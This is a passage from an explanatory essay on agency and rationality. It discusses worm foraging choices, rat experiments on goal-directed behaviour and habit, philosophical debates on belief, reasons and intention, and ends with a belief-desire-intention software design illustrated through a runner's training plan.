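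Some of the confusion comes from the word "rational". As Veit explains, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued in 2006 that different disciplines use it in three senses. Philosophers and psychologists are mainly interested in reasoning, and ask whether someone formed their beliefs in response to good reasons. Economists ask whether choices are consistent enough to maximise some utility function. Biologists ask whether behaviour maximises fitness, which takes the place of utility. Katzen and colleagues draw much the same distinction and stress that none of the three requires any of the others.

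The half-and-half worm is clearly rational in the economist's sense, though it does no reasoning. Houston's foraging animal maximises its fitness without choosing transitively. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, describes another such case, in which some animals occasionally try a food source that currently gives them less energy, to find out whether conditions have changed. Their choices can look intransitive, but the information is worth the energy they give up. Kacelnik and his co-authors conclude that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive.

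Veit infers that there is no single true theory of rationality, and that scientists should assume transitivity when it makes a model more useful and drop it when it doesn't. This is easy to accept for the economist's concept, which was always an as-if description. It is less helpful for judging whether a cycle is a mistake. As Sen argued, we can't judge that without knowing what the chooser is after.

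### Beliefs, learning and self-maintenance

A worm can obey GARP without believing anything about its food. In the chip, its head moves between the streams every few seconds, so it can respond to what it senses at the moment and needs no belief about food that is out of reach. Katzen and colleagues found that worms pump at almost the same rate in both foods. They eat more of one by bending their heads further towards it, which keeps them in it longer.

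The researchers also looked for a neural signal of utility in AWC, another pair of sensory neurons. AWC became much more active when the food changed from H to M, but across the seven pairs of densities its activity did not track the utility of what the worms ate or the value of either food. Eleven other pairs of neurons also respond to bacteria, so such a signal may exist elsewhere, but the utility function fits the worms' choices equally well whether or not it does.

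Another experiment in the same study offers a better hint of something like belief. Worms that had spent a day with both foods were more likely to go to H in a maze, even when a poison in the food paralysed them as soon as they reached it, so they must have chosen before eating from either patch. This could mean that they remembered H as the better food and expected to find it, or that experience had made the smell of H more attractive to them, with no expectation about what the food would be like. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a realist has no good reason yet to call the worm an intentional agent. Dennett could still say that it wants H, since this would help to predict where it goes.

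The worm is clearly an intelligent agent, and it comes closer than a bacterium to passing Kenton and colleagues' causal test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A worm learns to avoid an attractive odour that repeatedly comes without food. Dopamine seems necessary for at least some of this learning, because mutant worms that make very little of it did not come to prefer H more strongly after a day with both foods.

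The worm is also an agent in the sense that applies to organisms, since it turns bacteria into the muscle it uses to swallow more bacteria. Its cycle among three odours doesn't count against this, because a worm has to find enough to eat to keep itself going, but it doesn't have to rank everything it smells in a consistent order.

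## A rat pressing a lever: testing for belief and desire

A worm that heads for the better of two foods might expect to find it there, or the smell might simply attract it. Psychologists have spent decades finding ways to tell such explanations apart in rats. A hungry rat in a small box presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and soon the rat is pressing many times a minute. The pressing alone doesn't show that the rat wants a pellet and believes that pressing will produce one, though it seems natural to say so.

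Jonathan Bennett explains in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. The rat's pressing would make sense if it wanted food and believed that the lever delivered it, but also if it wanted exercise and believed that the lever was good to push against. An experimenter therefore has to change what the rat wants, or what it has reason to believe, and see whether the pressing changes to match.

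The pressing might also involve neither belief nor desire. According to the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike proposed in the early twentieth century, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. Each pellet makes the rat more likely to press the next time it is near the lever, without the rat needing any idea of what pressing will bring.

### Two criteria

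In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by belief and desire. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on the outcome's current value to the animal (the desire criterion). Behaviour that meets both criteria is goal-directed in the strict sense that animal-learning researchers use.

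Heyes and Dickinson wanted a test that some behaviour would fail. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they observe that people are tempted to explain even a sunflower turning towards the sun by what it wants. They argue that realists about belief and desire won't be credible until they can say when such explanations are wrong.

### Making the food undesirable

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic test of the desire criterion in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received a second kind from time to time regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats an aversion to one kind of pellet by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the kind they had pressed the lever for, and for others it was the free kind. The experimenters then returned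 the lever, which no longer produced pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

Each part of this design rules out another explanation. The rats became ill when there was no lever to press, so they could not have learned that pressing leads to illness. Both groups had the same injections, so illness in general could not explain the difference between them. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a more common control, in which a second group gets the same pellets and the same injections on separate days. These rats feel just as ill but have no reason to connect the illness with the pellets.

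The lack of pellets in the final test matters most. If pressing still produced them, the rat would taste the food it now dislikes after each press, which would discourage pressing even if the rat didn't know what the lever did. Without pellets, the new dislike can reduce pressing only if the rat remembers which food the lever used to bring. The law of effect predicts no reduction, because nothing has weakened the connection between the lever and the response.

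Other experimenters let the rat eat its fill of one food instead of making it ill. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. If the rat eats pellets until it is full and then mostly pulls the chain, a general loss of appetite or energy can't explain its preference for the chain.

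But sensitivity to value doesn't show that the rat knows what its action does. A rat will approach a place where food usually arrives, and *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* notes that it approaches less when the food loses its value. A rat could do this because it associates the place with food, without ever having learned that its actions made the food appear.

### Giving the food away

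The belief criterion needs an experiment that changes what the action accomplishes. Psychologists measure this with a difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it presses and never gets one otherwise. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter then also delivers pellets in 5 per cent of the other seconds, Δ*P* falls to zero, a change psychologists call contingency degradation. Pellets follow presses as often as before, so a simple version of the law of effect predicts that the rat will keep pressing. But rats generally press less, as we would expect if they have learned what difference pressing makes.

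A rat might also press less because the free food fills it up or keeps it busy at the tray. To rule this out, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson gave rats two actions that earned two different foods, then gave away only one of the foods. The rats mainly cut back on the action that earned that food. Researchers still use this design, as in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, where rats had ten days of such training after three days of practice with both actions.

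A rat can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 around a brief reminder of their training still pressed less when the food lost its value. But they seemed less sensitive than untreated rats to whether pressing produced the food, which a test for desire alone would not have shown.

### Learning to want

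In 1992 Balleine showed that a rat that knows how to get food doesn't always press more as soon as it becomes hungry. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before the experiment, then made them hungry and tested them with no food available. Only the rats that had already eaten that food while hungry pressed more. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept up their rate when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

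So hunger affects the pressing indirectly, by making the food better to eat, and a rat has to discover this by eating it. Psychologists call this process incentive learning. Balleine and Dickinson found a similar effect with illness. After a single bout of nausea, rats reduced their pressing only if they had tasted the food again before the test.

These results suggest that the rat acts on a stored estimate of how good the food is, which is closer to a desire for that food than to a bodily drive. They also show that the test can easily miss a desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to want sugar water more. If the rats' pressing didn't change, the researcher might conclude that they weren't acting on a desire. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that pressing does change with thirst, but only in rats that have already had the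 sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty.

### Chicks that had to run away from their food

In 1986 Wayne Hershberger tested chicks that were used to eating from a particular bowl. He put them in a runway where the bowl moved in the same direction as the chick, twice as fast. If a chick ran one metre towards the bowl, the bowl moved two metres away, and if the chick ran one metre away, the bowl followed by two metres. The chicks could therefore reach the food only by running away from it. They kept chasing it, and reached it only about 30 per cent of the time.

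The chicks did not adjust when running towards a food bowl took them farther from it, so their approach fails the belief criterion, even though it usually gets them fed. Someone who had only seen a chick run to a stationary bowl would say that it wanted food and believed that running would bring it closer.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that behaved in much the same way. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped, the signal came before food again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that understood what pecking did would have had no reason to start again, because it was getting food by not pecking.

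### Habits

Even a rat that starts out pressing for the food may not continue to do so. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 did not. Psychologists call pressing that persists in this way a habit. The sight of the lever or the box triggers it, and the rat presses even though it would refuse to eat the pellet.

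Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, followed the change in the same animals. Ten rats pressed a lever for half an hour a day, earning about one pellet a minute. Before each test, they had an hour with either these pellets or ordinary laboratory food. After 16 sessions, they pressed much less if they had just filled up on the pellets. After 31 sessions, the difference was not significant. So the same movement by the same rat might be the act of an intentional agent after 16 sessions but not about two weeks later.

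Bouton reports that as this shift occurs, control of pressing passes from the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum. This matters to realists because it suggests that goal-directed and habitual presses have different causes inside the rat, even when they look alike.

More practice does not always produce a habit, although researchers once thought practice was the main cause. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less for a devalued pellet, though about 360 were enough to create a habit when rats could press freely. Only half of the tones had brought a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, the rats formed a habit. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.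 *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) also suggests that the rate of reward matters, though the rats on the richer schedule received more food in total, which could have caused the difference.

| Experiment | Training | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iguchi and colleagues | 2 or 8 sessions | No |
| Iguchi and colleagues | 16 sessions | Yes |
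| Iguchi and colleagues | 31 sessions | No |
| Bouton | About 360 rewarded presses, free pressing | No |
| Bouton | About 1,054 rewarded presses, half the tones rewarded | Yes |
| *Effect of the reinforcement rate* | A reward available every 90 seconds on average | Yes |
| *Effect of the reinforcement rate* | A reward available every 15 seconds on average | No |

The rats with only 2 or 8 sessions had little time to form a habit. Those with 2 sessions pressed an unfamiliar lever about as readily as the one they had trained on, so they may not yet have learned which action brought food. A rat can therefore fail the test either because it has stopped using its knowledge or because it hasn't acquired any.

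The rat keeps its earlier knowledge after pressing becomes a habit. According to Bouton, an unexpected reward or a move to a different box can make pressing depend on the food's value again.

### How well do these results replicate?

Many laboratories, using different foods, species and methods, have found that rodents press less for devalued food after moderate training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with their heads held still pressed less for a flavour of nutritional drink after drinking it for 45 minutes than after drinking a different flavour.

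The evidence for habits is weaker, partly because researchers often infer a habit from the absence of a significant effect. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026) reports no significant reduction in pressing among 20 ordinary mice (*p* = 0.17), which the researchers interpreted as habit. Fifteen mice of another strain did press significantly less (*p* = 0.032), so the researchers concluded that this strain forms habits less easily. But a test with 20 mice can easily miss a moderate effect, and the result can be significant for one strain and not the other even if the strains don't really differ.

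Habits have been even harder to create in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies found no such effect of extra training. Two of them also found that most people in both groups hardly changed how much they pressed, and suggested that a single day might be enough to form a habit.

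Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, for example, or not been very full. So the researchers used money instead. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, using pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for equal earnings. Then they announced that one of the two would now cost the students money. The extra training made no difference, and most students cut back on the costly item. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. In data from two of the earlier studies, people were also more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had put them off it less.

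In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tested the belief criterion instead. During training, pressing a key won coins 60 per cent of the time and not pressing won nothing, so Δ*P* was 0.6. Then not pressing began to win coins 90 per cent of the time, which made Δ*P* −0.3. In the first experiment, 50 students had practised one key for 24 two-minute blocks and another for only 6. Their average rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second on the well-practised key and from 0.88 to 0.36 on the other. Practice had no reliable effect in two more experiments either, with 57 and 147 students. The students who kept pressing tended to be those who still thought it helped, so they seem to have been acting on a false belief.

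People may form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time to think. Molinero and colleagues cite work in which people made habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response. This finding may depend on the method, however. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found that two time-pressure tests gave different results, although a different group of people took each one.

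These failures cast doubt on laboratory methods for producing habits in people. They don't weaken the two criteria, which most of the volunteers met.

### Is an association a belief?

A sceptic might accept every result with rats and still deny that rats have beliefs. Perhaps the idea of pressing the lever just makes a rat think of a pellet, much as salt makes people think of pepper. Making that association doesn't amount to believing that salt causes pepper.

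de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can nevertheless capture the psychology of belief and desire. They distinguish theories in which the thought of a goal calls up the action that used to achieve it from theories in which the thought of an action calls up its outcome. The second kind comes closer to deciding, because the animal starts from something it could do and considers what would follow.

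Contingency degradation is the best evidence that rats learn more than a pairing, since presses and pellets are still paired after free pellets are added. The evidence isn't conclusive, because on some associative theories the free pellets make the box itself a signal for food, which weakens the connection between pressing and food.

Whether the rat has beliefs depends largely on how demanding a definition of "belief" we use. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, use "belief-like" for states that track what is probable and "desire-like" for states that track what is valuable to the agent. A belief-like state should change to fit the world, while an agent with a desire-like state does well if the world changes to fit that state. Neither kind of state needs to be conscious or resemble a sentence, and the trained rat plausibly has both.

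Yon and colleagues were defending this distinction against theorists who want to replace both beliefs and desires with predictions. On the rival view, a hungry rat predicts that it won't be hungry later, so it predicts that it will press the lever, and this second prediction makes it press. But a single prediction would then have to represent both how things are and what the agent is aiming for. Someone reaching for a mug, for example, needs to register that their hand isn't there yet while aiming to get it there. Yon and colleagues also point out that people with drug addictions can feel driven to take a substance they expect not to enjoy, which is hard to explain without separating what they expect from what moves them to act.

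### Does belief need language?

Donald Davidson, whose causal theory of action underlies the concept of an intentional agent, argued that animals without language have no beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Animal Minds* sets out three of his arguments.

One argument starts from how finely we distinguish beliefs. Someone can believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man. Similarly, a dog that barks up a tree after a cat might believe that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest thing in the yard. Davidson thought that only speech could justify choosing between such descriptions. David Armstrong replied that when we say what a dog believes, we usually mean only to identify the situation its belief is about, and leave open how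 the dog thinks of it. Others reply that experiments can narrow the options. Iguchi and colleagues' rats, for instance, pressed less after filling up on pellets than after filling up on ordinary food, so what they had learned about the lever concerned something more specific than food in general.

Davidson also argued that a belief about cats requires many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and that they continue to exist when out of sight. He thought we could never have good grounds for ascribing all of these to a creature that lacks speech. Critics reply that under such a strict requirement, two people could never have beliefs about the same thing, because no two people share all their background beliefs.

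Davidson's main argument is that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. He supported the first claim with the example of surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty, and Davidson held that being surprised involves recognising that one's earlier belief was false. For the second claim, he suggested that a creature can grasp the difference between true and false beliefs only by comparing its own beliefs with those of others, which requires language.

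Peter Carruthers rejects the first step. He argues that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket" and makes the creature alert. The creature needn't think about its beliefs. This seems right. A rat that adjusts its pressing when the lever stops making a difference has corrected a mistake, whether or not it has the concept of a mistake. Robert Lurz objects to the second step. People ascribe beliefs to animals by watching what they do, so an animal without language might in principle do the same with other animals.

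The philosopher Colin Allen thinks arguments like Davidson's try to settle too much in advance. Chemists worked out what gold is by comparing many samples and revising their concept as they went. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) proposes comparing animals, people and machines in many respects, including language. Another is whether a creature can treat its own perceptions as misleading. In one study, male vervet monkeys were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was hidden behind a one-way mirror. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that an animal without language might distinguish seeming to be unobserved from being unobserved.

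### Is the test too narrow?

Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's criteria in 1995. They argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, because one can always adjust some other assumption about what it wants or perceives. They also thought the criteria took too little account of how animals live and evolved. Hershberger's chicks, for example, still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching food works.

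Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and said they had never thought otherwise. A failed test might mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. They value the criteria for practical reasons, because everyday talk of belief and desire is so flexible that the hard part is finding anything that would count against it.

Their answer about the chicks relied on the pigeon that kept returning to its pecking. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking worked, the bird should have resumed pecking after a peck was followed by food. Instead, it resumed after getting food by not pecking. This is a good reply for the pigeon, but it doesn't show that the chicks went through the same cycle.

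Allen and Bekoff also argued that a mental state might have content without guiding action rationally. Possible examples are a predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state represents something for the animal, and not just for the scientist describing it, unless the animal uses it sensibly. Evolution makes much behaviour look sensible in natural conditions, whatever its immediate cause. To find out what an individual animal understands, an experimenter therefore has to create conditions evolution hasn't prepared it for, such as a bowl that retreats when the animal approaches.

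That justifies using unnatural tests, but it also means that we learn less from a failure than from a pass. Food bowls don't move away from chicks in nature, so a chick might have flexible knowledge about many things and still be unable to suppress its urge to run towards food. Hurley allows for this unevenness in *Making sense of animals*, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that are tied to particular contexts and that they can't apply elsewhere. On that view, it is better to ask whether a particular action is intentional than whether chicks or rats are intentional agents in general.

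### Agency without belief

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, allows that Davidson may be right about belief but argues that animals could still be agents. When a cockerel crosses a farmyard, we might say that it saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to reach the hens. Seeing, wanting and trying don't require the cockerel to hold any proposition true.

In Steward's view, an agent has four features: it can move at least part of its body, it has some kind of subjective point of view, it has at least simple mental states such as wanting and perceiving, and it settles some details of its own movements. Instinct may make a cockerel look for food, but the cockerel determines where and when it goes, and nothing beforehand makes those exact movements inevitable.

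She supports this with research on infants, who seem to understand agency before they understand belief. In one experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger one. After the obstacle disappeared, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, as if they had expected it to take the efficient route. They could expect this without ascribing any belief to the circle. Most psychologists think the ability to ascribe beliefs starts to develop only in the second year.

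The experiment shows how early people start to see agents, but not that they see them correctly, since the circle wasn't an agent. Steward agrees that our first impressions can be wrong. A paramecium looks purposeful under a microscope, but she thinks a few simple equations explain its movement and leave nothing for the paramecium itself to control. Tyler Burge, by contrast, counts the paramecium as a primitive agent.

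Steward doesn't claim to have proved that any animal meets all four conditions. The last is especially hard to test, because no lever experiment could show that a rat's movements were not inevitable. Her account does have an advantage in explaining habits. An overtrained rat presses out of habit, not for what pressing will bring, but it may still control how it approaches the lever and which paw it uses. So on Steward's view, it could be acting even when it fails Heyes and Dickinson's test.

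### The rat under the other three concepts

The rat is an intelligent agent. In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what pressing the lever does and sees whether the rat adapts, which is almost a direct application of Kenton and colleagues' causal test. A rat with a strong habit may fail this test until something draws its attention back to the outcome.

Rats also fit the concept of a rational agent fairly well. In the 1970s the economist John Kagel and colleagues gave rats a daily budget of lever presses to spend on two sweet drinks, one of them root beer. The researchers then changed the drinks' prices in presses and adjusted the budget so that each rat could still get its old mixture. The rats chose more of whichever drink had become cheaper, as consumer theory predicts. Habits complicate this result, because a rat that works for pellets it would refuse to eat seems to value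 them when pressing but not when eating. An economist could treat pressing and eating as separate choices, but would then have to give up the assumption that the rat presses for the sake of the pellets.

As an organism, the rat is an agent whichever way it presses, because it uses the food it eats to build and repair its body. Pressing for food that has made it ill doesn't help it do this, but the rat still breathes, digests and keeps itself warm while it presses.

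## A person keeping to a plan: agency as intentional action

A rat presses a lever for food it can have within seconds, but people also act on decisions they made months earlier. Suppose Ruth decides in January to run a marathon in May. She has never run farther than five kilometres. She pays the entry fee, finds a training plan with four runs a week and mostly keeps to it until the race.

Philosophers of action built the concept of an intentional agent around people like Ruth, so nobody doubts that she is one. They disagree about what kind of thing her intentions are and how those intentions are connected to what she does.

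### Asking her why

Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in 1957 that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells her example of a man who is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he could answer that he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he could answer that he is pumping water, and then that he is poisoning the people in the house, since the water is poisoned. Each answer describes the same activity more fully, and the answers run from means to ends.

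Ruth can give answers like these at six o'clock on a Tuesday morning. She is tying her shoes because she is going for a run, and she is going for a run because she is training for the marathon. The noise of her front door wakes the neighbour's dog. If the neighbour asks why she is waking the dog, Ruth will say that she didn't know she was. So the same behaviour can be intentional under one description, going for a run, and unintentional under another, waking the dog.

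Anscombe concluded that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. This knowledge sets a standard for the action. If Ruth sets out to run ten kilometres and stops at nine, then, in the phrase Anscombe borrowed from Aristotle, "the mistake is in the performance", whereas if she runs nine and records ten in her training diary, the mistake is in the diary.

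Some critics think that requiring knowledge is too strict. If her watch has stopped, Ruth might intentionally be running at the pace she needs for a four-hour marathon without knowing that she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that people who say "I didn't realise I was doing that" usually mean that they had no idea at all. The neighbour's question therefore shows only that Ruth must have some awareness of what she does intentionally, which is less than knowledge.

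### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Ruth has two good reasons to enter the race. Her doctor has told her to get fitter, and she wants to raise money for the hospice that cared for her father. Suppose she enters only because of the hospice. Both reasons would make sense of her decision, so what makes one of them the reason she acted on?

In the 1963 article that opens *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that the reason a person acts on causes the action. This "primary reason" consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ruth, for example, wants to do something that helps the hospice and believes that entering the race will help it. Pro attitudes include moral principles, long-held values and whims. A man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

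Davidson was arguing against philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that giving a reason makes an action intelligible without naming its cause. One of them, A. I. Melden, argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver's intention to signal can't be independent of his signalling, since he wouldn't be signalling intentionally without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of sunburn. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sunlight and the burn are separate things.

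Some philosophers still try to pick out the real reason without mentioning causes. They could say that Ruth would have entered even if she had been fit, but not if the race had done nothing for the hospice. This test works in simple cases, but it has trouble if the doctor's advice would have persuaded her when the hospice didn't. She would then have entered either way, although the hospice was still her reason. Davidson's account handles this case more easily, because it concerns what actually moved her.

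### The climber's hand

Davidson himself found the most serious problem with this theory. In a 1973 essay, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His belief and desire have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally, or really done anything at all.

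Davidson took a related example from Daniel Bennett. A gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired intentionally, and his wish to kill the man led to the death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. Philosophers call such sequences deviant causal chains. To exclude them, defenders of the theory have to require that beliefs and desires cause the action "in the right way", and then explain what the right way is.

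Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, so that nothing like an attack of nerves comes between them. But nerve impulses and muscle contractions always come between an intention and the movement it causes. We would need to know why the climber's nervousness stops the movement from being intentional when those steps do not.

Mele and Paul Moser added that events must follow the agent's plan, which excludes the case of the pigs. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this replaces the gunman's intention to kill with the narrower intention to kill by a bullet to the chest, and that anyone can invent a new accident to fit the narrower intention. For example, the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. A plan that ruled out every such accident would be far more detailed than the plans people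 act on. Even a perfect match with the plan isn't enough to make the killing intentional. In another of Di Nucci's cases, an invisible superhero catches a stray bullet and steers it along the exact path the gunman intended.

Markus Schlosser proposed that the mental states must cause the movement in virtue of their content, meaning what they are about. He argued that nervousness isn't about anything, so the climber's wish doesn't cause his hand to move in virtue of its content. But the content of the climber's thought, that he could drop his companion, surely makes him nervous.

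Several philosophers have developed a more promising repair, which requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the climber were letting go intentionally, he would open his hand wider on a sticky rope, and he would do something else if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. His trembling hand makes no such adjustments. This explains the climber's case well, but the superhero's case is still a problem, because the bullet's path is sensitive to the gunman's plan only through somebody else's efforts.

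Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends Davidson's view that trying to spell out the right way is hopeless. Davidson reasoned that a complete account would amount to a law that people always act when certain conditions hold, and he thought no strict law could connect beliefs and desires with bodily movements. If he was right, we can know that Ruth's wish to help the hospice caused her to enter the race, but we can't turn "caused in the right way" into a definition of intentional action.

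### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action because the person is guiding it as it happens, not because of what happened beforehand, as other philosophers had thought. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he does nothing. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to step in if necessary.

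On a long downhill stretch, Ruth may pay no attention to her legs for minutes at a time. She is still guiding them as long as she would step round a loose stone if she came to one. The climber, by contrast, is not guiding his hand as it loosens.

But bodies adjust in many ways that people do not guide. Ruth's pupils, for example, widen as the light fades. Frankfurt therefore had to distinguish guidance by a person from guidance by some mechanism in the person's body, which is about as hard as saying what "the right way" means. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Hyman's suggestion that human actions result from a person's cognitive and motor systems working together. This could help, because the widening of Ruth's pupils does not require thought and so would probably not count as an action.

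Di Nucci sides with Frankfurt and says that deviant chains bother us only because the agent lacks control. He also considers a superhero who stands ready to correct the bullet's path but never needs to, and accepts that both the superhero and the gunman might then have killed intentionally. That is hard to believe, because a driving instructor with a foot over the spare brake is ready to intervene for the whole lesson, yet the pupil is driving.

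Frankfurt's idea also conflicts less with Davidson's than it first appears to. Kieran Setiya, for instance, holds that when someone acts intentionally, a desire both causes the movement and continues to guide it. Philosophers still disagree about whether beliefs, desires or intentions have to do the guiding. Either way, guidance explains how Ruth keeps her footing on a hill much better than it explains why she is out running on a dark morning in March.

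### Why Bratman made intention a third state

In 1963 Davidson thought that an intention was nothing more than the agent's reasons. He later changed his mind because someone can intend to act but do nothing. His example is a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer. Likewise, on the evening Ruth decides to run a marathon, she already has that intention while sitting on the sofa. Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

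Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that neither a desire nor a judgement of this kind can do what an intention does. Suppose Ruth is considering two marathons on the same Sunday, one along the coast and one through the hills. She finds them equally attractive, and further thought wouldn't change that. But she can only run one, so she chooses the coast. Her desires and her opinion of the two races haven't changed, but she now has an intention, which Bratman regarded as a third kind of state alongside belief and desire.

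According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention plays several roles in Bratman's theory. It settles a question, so that Ruth can stop deliberating. It resists reconsideration. If she reopened the choice every evening, there would be no point in booking a hotel by the sea. It also prompts reasoning about means, because someone who intends to run on the coast in May has to work out how to train, how to get there and where to sleep. Each of these plans requires smaller ones.

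Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Ruth can sensibly want to run the marathon and also want to go to her cousin's wedding that day, but she can't sensibly intend to do both if she believes they clash.

Other philosophers doubt that intention is a state separate from acting. From January to May Ruth is training for a marathon, even while she is asleep. Michael Thompson and others treat deciding, preparing and running as phases of one long activity, with no important break between intending and doing. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the ordinary requirements on anyone in the middle of an action, such as taking the necessary steps before it is too late, already cover everything Bratman introduced intentions to explain. This is persuasive once Ruth has started training, but less so on the evening when she chooses between two equally good races, because something has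 changed before she takes any step.

### A program that keeps its intentions

Bratman explained how intentions help creatures with limited time to think. Computers have limited time too, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned his theory into a design for software. A belief-desire-intention program stores the information it treats as true, its goals and the actions it has committed to, and it repeats a loop that has seven steps in the version they published in 1995. The steps below use Ruth in place of the program. On Monday evening, a friend invites her to dinner on Tuesday at seven, the time she had set aside for a run.

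1. Generate options. She could decline, accept and run before work instead, or accept and miss the run.
2. Deliberate. She chooses to accept and run before work.
3. Update intentions. "Run at seven in the evening" gives way to "dinner at seven" and "run at six in the morning".
4. Execute. She carries out the next small step, which is to set her alarm.
5. Collect new events. A weather report says that the river has flooded her usual path.
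6. Drop whatever has succeeded. The alarm is set, so she no longer needs an intention to set it.
7. Drop whatever has become impossible. She gives up the intention to run by the river but keeps the intention to run.

The loop then starts again with the flood as a new event, and she picks a route through the town. She never reconsiders her plan to run the marathon, although that plan determines which options are worth considering.

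Rao and Georgeff distinguished three policies for when such a program should drop an intention. If Ruth breaks her leg in April, a blindly committed program in her place would keep the intention until it believed it had run the race. A single-minded program would drop the intention once it believed that running had become impossible. An open-minded program would also drop it if finishing a marathon stopped being one of its goals. David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often a program should reconsider, using a simulated world in which targets appeared and vanished. Programs that reconsidered frequently did better than those that rarely did when the world changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly. This supports Bratman's claim that resisting reconsideration can be sensible for an agent that can't think about everything at once.

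Dennett might accept that the program has intentions, because it has states that do the jobs Bratman described. A realist would also ask what makes a stored symbol mean "run at six".

### Acting intentionally without maximising expected utility

Ruth's plan and her reasons don't settle whether she is a rational agent in the economist's sense. With sure outcomes, such as bundles of fruit, the test was whether any utility function could fit the choices. When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually ask for more. They start from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible prize a probability, and they impose these axioms on any lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*:

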